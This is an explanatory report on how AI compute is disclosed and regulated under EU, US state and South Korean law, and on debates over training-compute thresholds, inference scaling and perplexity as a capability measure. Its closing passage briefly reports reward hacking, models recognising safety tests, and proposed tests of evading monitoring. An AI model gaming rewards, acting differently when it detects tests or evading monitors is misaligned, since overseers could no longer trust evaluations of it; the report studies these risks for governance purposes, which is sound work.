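OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss-120b than about most of its models, but important figures are still missing. Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute is more than twice the total calculated from the reported GPU-hours. To reach that estimate in the reported hours, the chips would have needed to run at about 66% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the utilisation and the hours spent on post-training.

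A short statement could read as follows:

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP assuming 30% utilisation. The hours may not include post-training, and OpenAI gives no figure for earlier experiments. The trained model fits on one 80 GB GPU and needs about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, excluding attention. It scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME at the high reasoning level without tools. OpenAI does not state the hardware used for that test or the average answer length.

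| Stage | Item | Figure | Basis or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip | Nvidia H100 | Published, but without the number of chips |
| Training | Chip-hours | 2.1 million | Published, but may exclude post-training |
| Training | Utilisation | Not stated | 30% assumed |
| Training | Compute | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimated from the chip-hours and assumed utilisation |
| Training | Earlier experiments | Not stated | Total development compute unknown |
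| Running | Smallest hardware | One 80 GB GPU | Published, with most parameters at 4.25 bits |
| Running | Compute per token | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | Calculated from 5.1 billion active parameters, without attention |
| Running | Hardware for the AIME test | Not stated | Needed to repeat the test on the same setup |
| Running | Tokens per AIME answer | Not stated | Needed to calculate compute per answer |

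## What the law requires developers to report

No law requires OpenAI to publish the figures missing from its description of gpt-oss-120b. The European Union, three US states and South Korea use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but most of these laws don't require developers to report how much compute they used. The EU requires developers to document compute for both training and inference, though they don't have to publish it.

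### The EU's thresholds

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. By the 6PD formula, a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

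The 10²³ level is only an indicator, because a model below it can still qualify if it is versatile enough, and a model that is too specialised can fall outside the rules even if it exceeds that level. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and games as examples of specialised uses. GraphCast forecasts weather, so it would be outside these rules however much compute its training took.

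The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute is as capable as the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute this way. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

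A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. A company planning to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens can calculate in advance that training will take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts. The notification includes the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. The developer can also argue, for example with benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the threshold implies, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

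A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu presents these two fallbacks as the general rule. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the training compute is nearly four times the higher fallback.

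A company that modifies an existing model usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### The Model Documentation Form

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) shows developers how to meet the Act's documentation requirements and sets out the required information in a *Model Documentation Form*. The table lists the form's computing fields. The last column shows what Meta could enter for Llama 3.1 405B, based on its published figures and calculations from them.

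| Field | What the developer enters | Who may see it | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | AI Office | 80 days, 1 million H100-days |
| Training time, as a range | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | National authorities | 1–3 months |
| Training computation | FLOP to two significant figures | AI Office | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Training computation, rounded | Order of magnitude | National authorities | 10²⁵ |
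| Training energy | Megawatt-hours to two significant figures | AI Office and national authorities | 22,000, for the chips alone |
| Inference computation | FLOP for a benchmark task, to two significant figures | AI Office and national authorities | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Inference task and hardware | A description of both | AI Office and national authorities | Generating 100,000 tokens on 16 H100s |
| Required hardware | Hardware needed to use the model | Companies that build on the model | Sixteen 80 GB GPUs at 16-bit precision |

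For training time, the developer also states which period it measured. The form allows rounding to one significant figure. Llama's GPU-hours come to 1.29 million chip-days, which could therefore be entered as 1 million, leaving out 22% of them.

The Commission's form does not prescribe a method for measuring or estimating training computation, so the developer describes the method it used. The developer can also estimate energy use. If a cloud provider withholds information needed for the estimate, the developer can enter "N/A" but should say what kind of information is missing.

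For inference, the developer chooses the task and the hardware. The form's example is generating 100,000 tokens on 64 A100s. At 2 operations per parameter per token, Llama would need 2 × 405 billion × 100,000 ≈ 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for this task, leaving out attention. The reported figure gives the AI Office the computation per token, but the form has no field for the length of a typical answer or the number of tokens customers use. The AI Office therefore can't calculate the total compute used to run the model or how many chips the service uses.

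The required-hardware field is for companies that build the model into their own products. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama needs 810 GB, more than the 640 GB in a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, so those companies would need two of them. A developer that offers its model only through an API can enter "N/A", and its customers then learn nothing about the hardware. They don't see the inference computation either, although it could help them compare models.

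Developers don't have to publish any of these entries. The code encourages them to consider doing so, but requires them to publish only contact details for requests. The AI Office must request the entries intended for it, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. Developers must give companies that build on the model the entries intended for them, even if those companies don't ask.

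The form gives national authorities rounded figures for training but precise ones for inference, so they can partly undo the rounding. For Llama, the rounded figures would show only that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But dividing the inference figure, 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 100,000 tokens, by the number of tokens and then by 2 gives exactly 405 billion parameters. National authorities also receive the number of training tokens to at least one significant figure, which for Llama would be 20 trillion. Putting the parameter and token counts into 6PD gives 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within 30% of Meta's own total.

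Using the form is optional. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. Meta did not sign it, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain the form. Companies that haven't signed still have to document their models under the Act but can choose another format.

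Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a developer can't charge for the model and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The training compute of gpt-oss-120b is an estimated 2.2 to 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so OpenAI may not have to document it.

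### Microsoft's request to delete the inference field

The inference field was controversial during drafting. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* recommended deleting it, on the grounds that the AI Act covers only compute used in development. The paper also listed inference compute among several items that could expose trade secrets without clear value to regulators. It names no author, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

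The final form keeps the field and explains its legal basis in a footnote. The Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, which the drafters took to include both training and inference. They limited the field to computation because energy use in inference depends on more than the model.

Microsoft was right that the Act's requirement on computing resources refers to training. But the energy requirement is separate and its wording isn't limited to training, so the drafters' reading is reasonable. Their use of FLOP in place of energy is harder to justify, because the same computation can use much more energy on one chip than on another.

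The inference field is also more useful to regulators than Microsoft suggested, because it can help them check the training figure. The form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. An official who put DeepSeek-V3's total into 6PD would get a figure 18 times too high and might wrongly suspect the developer of hiding a model above the threshold. The official can avoid this by calculating active parameters from the inference field.

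The same calculation supports Microsoft's point about trade secrets. Confidentiality reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

Microsoft's other requests had mixed results. It objected to describing where a model's architecture departs from the standard one, and the final form requires only a general description. It wanted to report the amount of training data as a range, but developers must still give the AI Office the amount to two significant figures. The form also still requires a description of the models and methods used to generate synthetic data.

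### The US: an executive order and three state laws

The US federal government had a reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, applied to companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. These companies had to tell the government about their training activities, their security measures, who held the model's parameters and the results of safety tests.

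The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. It defined these as clusters in a single data centre with fast internal links and a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that peak would take about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

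California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer makes. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold. The law doesn't explain how to count synthetic data, a teacher model or failed experiments.

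New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) has the same threshold and wording on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed a cost threshold and a provision on distilled models. A small model is therefore no longer covered just because it was distilled from a very large one.

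Both laws apply once a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. They do not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on another developer's model, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Whether they cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is less clear. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning on a model above 10²⁶ would not make a company a frontier developer.

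Neither law requires developers to disclose the amount of compute, even for training. The public report on a new model has to include:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date, languages and types of output
- the intended uses and any restrictions

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish their safety frameworks. A reader can infer at most that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and cannot tell whether it took 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 10²⁷.

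New York could require a compute figure without passing a new law. Large developers must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can decide what information the statement must contain and can consider further reporting requirements. The law currently lists the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to keep their own record of the computing assumptions they use to decide whether the law covers them.

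California has less flexibility to change which developers its law covers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust this, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says it is the first to require annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, although the audits and most other duties don't start until 2028. President Trump's policy framework calls on Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development, which could put all three laws at risk.

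### South Korea and the laws compared

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 gives safety duties to developers of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set by decree. The systems must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced they are and how serious their risks are. These developers must identify and reduce risks, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't require them to report inference compute.

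| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Is inference compute reported? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator | Training compute | Yes, for one benchmark task | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Not in the notification, but in the documentation | Commission |
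| EU, modified models | One third of the original's training compute | Compute used for the modification | No separate requirement | AI Office, on request |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Training, with no rule on fine-tuning | No, but cluster capacity was | Federal government |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | No | The public and the Office of Emergency Services |
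| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | No | The public and the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2028 | 10²⁶ operations | Training | No | The public, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with other conditions | Cumulative training compute | No | Ministry of Science and ICT |

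Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Meta must provide the documentation even though the model's parameters are open, because the exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. Meta released the model before August 2025, so it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Another company that modified Llama would take on a developer's duties if it used more than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to do so. At the speed Meta's chips achieved, that would take 8.8 million H100-hours and cost almost $18 million at $2 an hour, far more than most fine-tuning requires.

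The model is below all the 10²⁶ thresholds, so it triggers no duties in the three US states or South Korea. It would also have been exempt from Biden's order, and its 16,384 training chips, with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would not have counted as a large cluster.

To reach 10²⁶ operations, Meta would have to use another 6.2 × 10²⁵ on Llama, enough to generate about 77 trillion tokens. None of that computation would count toward a threshold if Llama generated the tokens for customers, but it would presumably all count if Llama generated them during reinforcement learning.

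### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

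Neither set appears to have focused on compute. But the AI Office can request any part of a model's documentation, and the Commission hasn't named the companies that received the first set, so it could obtain compute figures without the public knowing.

The EU has also amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus. The changes listed in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These changes don't affect the compute thresholds or the rules for documenting compute.

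None of the laws in the table limits how much compute a developer may use for inference, and no bill in the EU or the US appears to propose such a limit. Some US lawmakers have proposed requiring a "kill switch", which Soares describes as the option to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks. That would stop inference in an emergency but would not limit it at other times. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California recommended new legislation on safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency responses. These are recommendations, so SB 53's definition still applies.

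California's first annual review of that definition is due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Total inference compute would not easily meet either criterion, because it depends on how many people use the model after release, and only the companies running the model have the records.

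## Whether training compute thresholds still pick out the right models

When California's Department of Technology reviews the definition in SB 53, it will have to judge whether 10²⁶ training operations still separates models that need oversight from those that don't. A threshold can fail by covering harmless models or missing dangerous ones. It is more likely to miss dangerous ones if developers can get the same ability from less training, for example by using more inference.

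### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the main defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that training compute should be an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that tests and risk assessments should then determine what the developer must do about each one.

Erben, Heim and their colleagues give four reasons for choosing training compute as the filter. A developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release. Outsiders can check it, and a cloud provider may be able to do so without seeing proprietary information. Compute rises with spending, so a threshold mostly affects companies with large budgets. More capable models also tend to use more compute, although better methods keep reducing the amount needed for the same result. They consider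 training compute the best measure available before release.

Some false alarms are acceptable when a compute threshold is used as a filter. In the EU, a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk, so a false alarm leads to some testing and paperwork. A missed model, however, may get no scrutiny at all.

Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not to track a fixed level of ability. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year. At that rate, the largest training run would be 16 to 25 times as large after two years. They also cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year, so an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 2.8 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ two years later.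 Legislators who want to cover only the leading models therefore have to keep raising the threshold, while those worried about a particular ability have to keep lowering it.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the link between training compute and risk is too unstable to support a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, summarises the argument: more compute doesn't always mean more risk, the relationship changes over time, and some abilities come from how people use a model.

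DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ and performed similarly or worse. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between them, so the EU presumes systemic risk only for Llama.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. If Anthropic counts training compute as the laws do, most of its 2026 models are below the thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, although Anthropic is one of the leading developers. A single model above the threshold would still make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's law, but the law's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to models below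 it.

Erben and colleagues accept part of Hooker's criticism. They write that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability has weakened because of inference, synthetic data and models that learn from their own output. A loose correlation can still be good enough for a filter, as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold. The dispute is therefore largely about how far below a threshold a dangerous model could be.

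### Ord's argument about inference

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) argues that developers were gaining less from larger pre-training runs and had turned to inference for further progress. The effect on training compute thresholds depends on whether developers use the extra inference after release or during training.

After release, more inference can raise a model's performance without changing its training compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. The EU's systemic-risk threshold and all the 10²⁶ thresholds would cover only the second model.

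Ord expects people to do this first for a few important tasks, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion active parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. An ordinary answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 10,000 times as much inference takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. About 500 million of these longer answers would use as much computation as training the larger model. A popular service could reach that number, so it would have reason to train the larger model instead. Someone who wanted only a handful of answers, perhaps for a harmful purpose, could use the smaller model and avoid nearly all of that computation.

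Ord also writes that methods of using more inference often reach a point where additional computation doesn't help, and that getting past it takes substantial research. But developers were making progress. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Developers can also use inference during training. They can run a model for longer to produce better text, proofs or programs, keep the best, and train the next model on them. If this only supplies more good data for pre-training, Ord expects little change for governance, because training compute would start growing again and thresholds would work as before.

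The process could also repeat, with each improved model producing better training data for the next. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and gives AlphaGo Zero's self-play as the example. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The network had therefore learned much of what the search found, and a language model trained this way might be very capable even when it answers quickly.

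Whether such a process would cross a threshold depends on which computation the rule counts. Generating moves took about 99.8% of AlphaGo Zero's computation. If a language model were trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in the same proportions, a rule that counted only updates to the parameters would count only 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ord assumes that the EU counts inference during training, in which case the model would cross the threshold. But he adds that the rules require oversight only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. A company could use much stronger models internally without outsiders knowing.

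This may overstate the gap, because developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold, and Ansari cites a legal analysis that found only narrow exceptions for AI systems used inside a company. Even so, the Commission can learn little about what a model can do from a notification about its compute.

The October report is milder than Ord's February 2025 version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Ord first wrote that inference after release would "derail" governance by compute thresholds, then changed this to "potentially undermine". The later version adds that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. Ord was also more cautious about repeated self-training in October, changing "explosive growth" in capabilities to "more rapid growth"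 and noting that no developer was known to have made the method work for language models. Both versions include the example of a 10²⁴ model performing like a 10²⁷ one.

### What the measurements support

Ord's example trades four orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training. That rate is realistic, since it falls within the range of 1.2 to 1.4 from Ruiloba Portilla's data. But the data cover only one tenfold difference in training compute, so applying the rate to a thousandfold difference assumes that it holds for two more tenfold differences.

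The plateaus in the same data are a good reason to doubt that. Models with more training also scored higher at any number of tokens, and their developers can add inference too. A regulator looking for the 10 or 20 most capable models can therefore still expect to find most of them among those with the most training.

This doesn't help a regulator who is worried about a fixed level of ability. A plateau may stop a 10²⁴ model from matching a 10²⁷ one, but the measurements suggest that it can match a 10²⁵ model on some tasks, which is enough for the EU threshold to miss it. The problem is more serious for an outright ban, which has no later round of tests to correct mistakes. The proposal by MIRI's Technical Governance Team that prompted Ruiloba Portilla's analysis would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². If inference can make up for 10 times less training compute,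 a ban meant to exclude what a 10²⁴ model can do would have to start at 10²³.

The plateaus may also not be firm limits. Scores on a test can't exceed 100%, so a curve flattens near the top even if ability keeps increasing. The analysis also left out repeated attempts. Newer models levelled off later than older ones, so a limit measured in 2026 may not apply in 2027.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a model with 4 billion parameters that used extra inference to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results suggest that extra inference can narrow the gap between models, but a few benchmarks can't show that the weaker model would match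 the stronger one on dangerous tasks.

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for ICML 2026, uses DeepSeek-R1 as its main example. R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, a leading model. The comparison doesn't establish that inference made the difference, because both models reason at length, R1 had additional training in reasoning, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute.

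The evidence for Ord's other concern, repeated self-training, is weaker. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that makes the best use of their training compute. Smaller models make it cheaper to generate training data, but they also make it cheaper to serve customers, and the trend is consistent with either motive.

### Proposed repairs

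The simplest fix is to count all the inference a developer uses during training. The European Commission already counts most of it, with exceptions such as public synthetic data. Full counting would reveal a process like AlphaGo Zero's but would not cover inference after release. It is also hard to check, because 6PD leaves out the compute used to generate text, so an auditor would need the developer's own records. A higher total also does not always mean a more capable model. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4. He estimates that the post-training used about 10²⁶ FLOP, apparently without improving the model much.

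A combined index would include inference after release. In the February version, Ord suggested a rule of thumb for estimating a model's ability:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The weight of 0.7 is consistent with Ruiloba Portilla's figure, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.71. But the 2023 rules of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson imply weights from about 0.5 to 1, depending on the task. The table applies three weights to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

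| Inference, relative to normal use | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.7 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 100 times | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 times | 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |

The choice of weight changes the result by a factor of 100 at 10,000 times the normal inference. The index also keeps rising after real performance plateaus, and someone would have to define "normal" use. Ord's own objection was that such a threshold would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself. The same parameters could be below the threshold for one question and above it for the next. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't calculate the index in advance, because other people decide how to run it. The October version leaves out both the formula and Ord's objection.

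In both versions, Ord keeps another option, which is to set a high threshold for all models, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models with post-training that lets them use a lot of inference. This regulates the model itself, so the result doesn't change with each question. But leading developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so only the lower threshold would matter for most new models. It would cover gpt-oss-120b and many other models far from the frontier.

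Caparelli Piochi would instead change what developers test and report. Safety tests with a fixed amount of inference can miss what a model does with more, and smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times as large at standard settings. Developers' own safety policies have the same weakness, according to *The Inference Gap*. The paper proposes three additions to the EU's code of practice:

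- developers declare the maximum amount of reasoning a customer can select for each call to the model
- they test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum
- they record the full reasoning in high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request

The EU has already taken a step in this direction. As Ansari notes, the AI Act's threshold does not cover inference, but Ord points out that the code of practice requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. If developers declared the inference budget they tested with, others could see how thoroughly they had done this.

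However, a limit for each call is too narrow, because an AI agent can make hundreds of calls during one task, as Caparelli Piochi notes. With a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that made 300 calls could use 30 million tokens, but the declaration would show only the 100,000. The budget should therefore cover the whole task. Caparelli Piochi also says that an agent's combined inference can far exceed the model's training compute. That can be true of all the tasks a service handles taken together, but not of an ordinary single task. For a model of R1's size, 30 million tokens take about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute.

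Testing at the maximum budget can also miss abilities that depend on other software. Goemans and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw. Outside developers have built similar systems. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is a more realistic standard than a token limit. They acknowledge that a developer may still not anticipate everything others will build.

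Recording the reasoning helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and Caparelli Piochi calls ensuring this an open research problem. The proposal also doesn't cover small models that acquire abilities through distillation. For open-weight models, it can require only a statement in the documentation, because the developer doesn't control the hardware they run on.

Ansari's survey rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. It rates 15 of them highly because a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but that doesn't mean a regulator could rely on them. The high rating also assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has limited skill and resources. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. The ratings are based on large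 commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging controls on models run on private computers.

A second person rated seven of the 20 methods, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two. The agreement is reasonable, but seven methods are too few to establish how reliable the ratings are. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy than monitoring training runs. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen, since regulators need some way to choose which models to examine.

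### Measuring ability instead

Another response is to replace training compute with a more direct measure of capabilities. The EU can already classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute, but Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow this.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers calculate during pre-training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends comparing models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The test records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability), so a lower number means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely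 tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

Those two values come from OpenAI's models, tested on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross them until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

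One clear advantage of perplexity over training compute is that it reflects better methods as well as larger runs. If a discovery halved the compute needed to train a given model, that model would be easier to keep under a FLOP threshold, but a perplexity limit would apply to it as before. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of such discoveries as soon as 2027.

The same essay lists several weaknesses of perplexity. Developers use different test data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Most importantly for the dispute about thresholds, perplexity doesn't measure the gains from reasoning, so OpenAI's proposed measure misses them just as training compute does.

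The way a model divides text into tokens can also change the result. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model scores 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If another model divides the same passage into 900 tokens and predicts it equally well, its score is 1.01. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in how its models divide text, and reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens would solve the tokenization problem.

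Mowshowitz also points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. This supports Ord's account of those years. But perplexity improved quickly in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Pre-training was therefore still a source of progress, although Ord's argument suggested it might stop being one.

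Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December 2026. IT之家 reports that Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but argued that perplexity was not enough to limit the risks, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. In the reply, Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability, which is based on one from Epoch AI.

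| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training result but scored 130, 133 and 140. This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which combines perplexity with other measurements in a way OpenAI has not specified.

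Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. A developer could train on the test text if it were public. Keeping it secret would require an independent body to hold it and run the tests. A limit on pre-training might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models showed less misaligned behaviour than smaller ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes this result hard to interpret.

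The alternatives Kaplan prefers include:

- benchmarks of the finished model
- direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring
- measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors working inside companies
- a delay before a new model helps to build its successor

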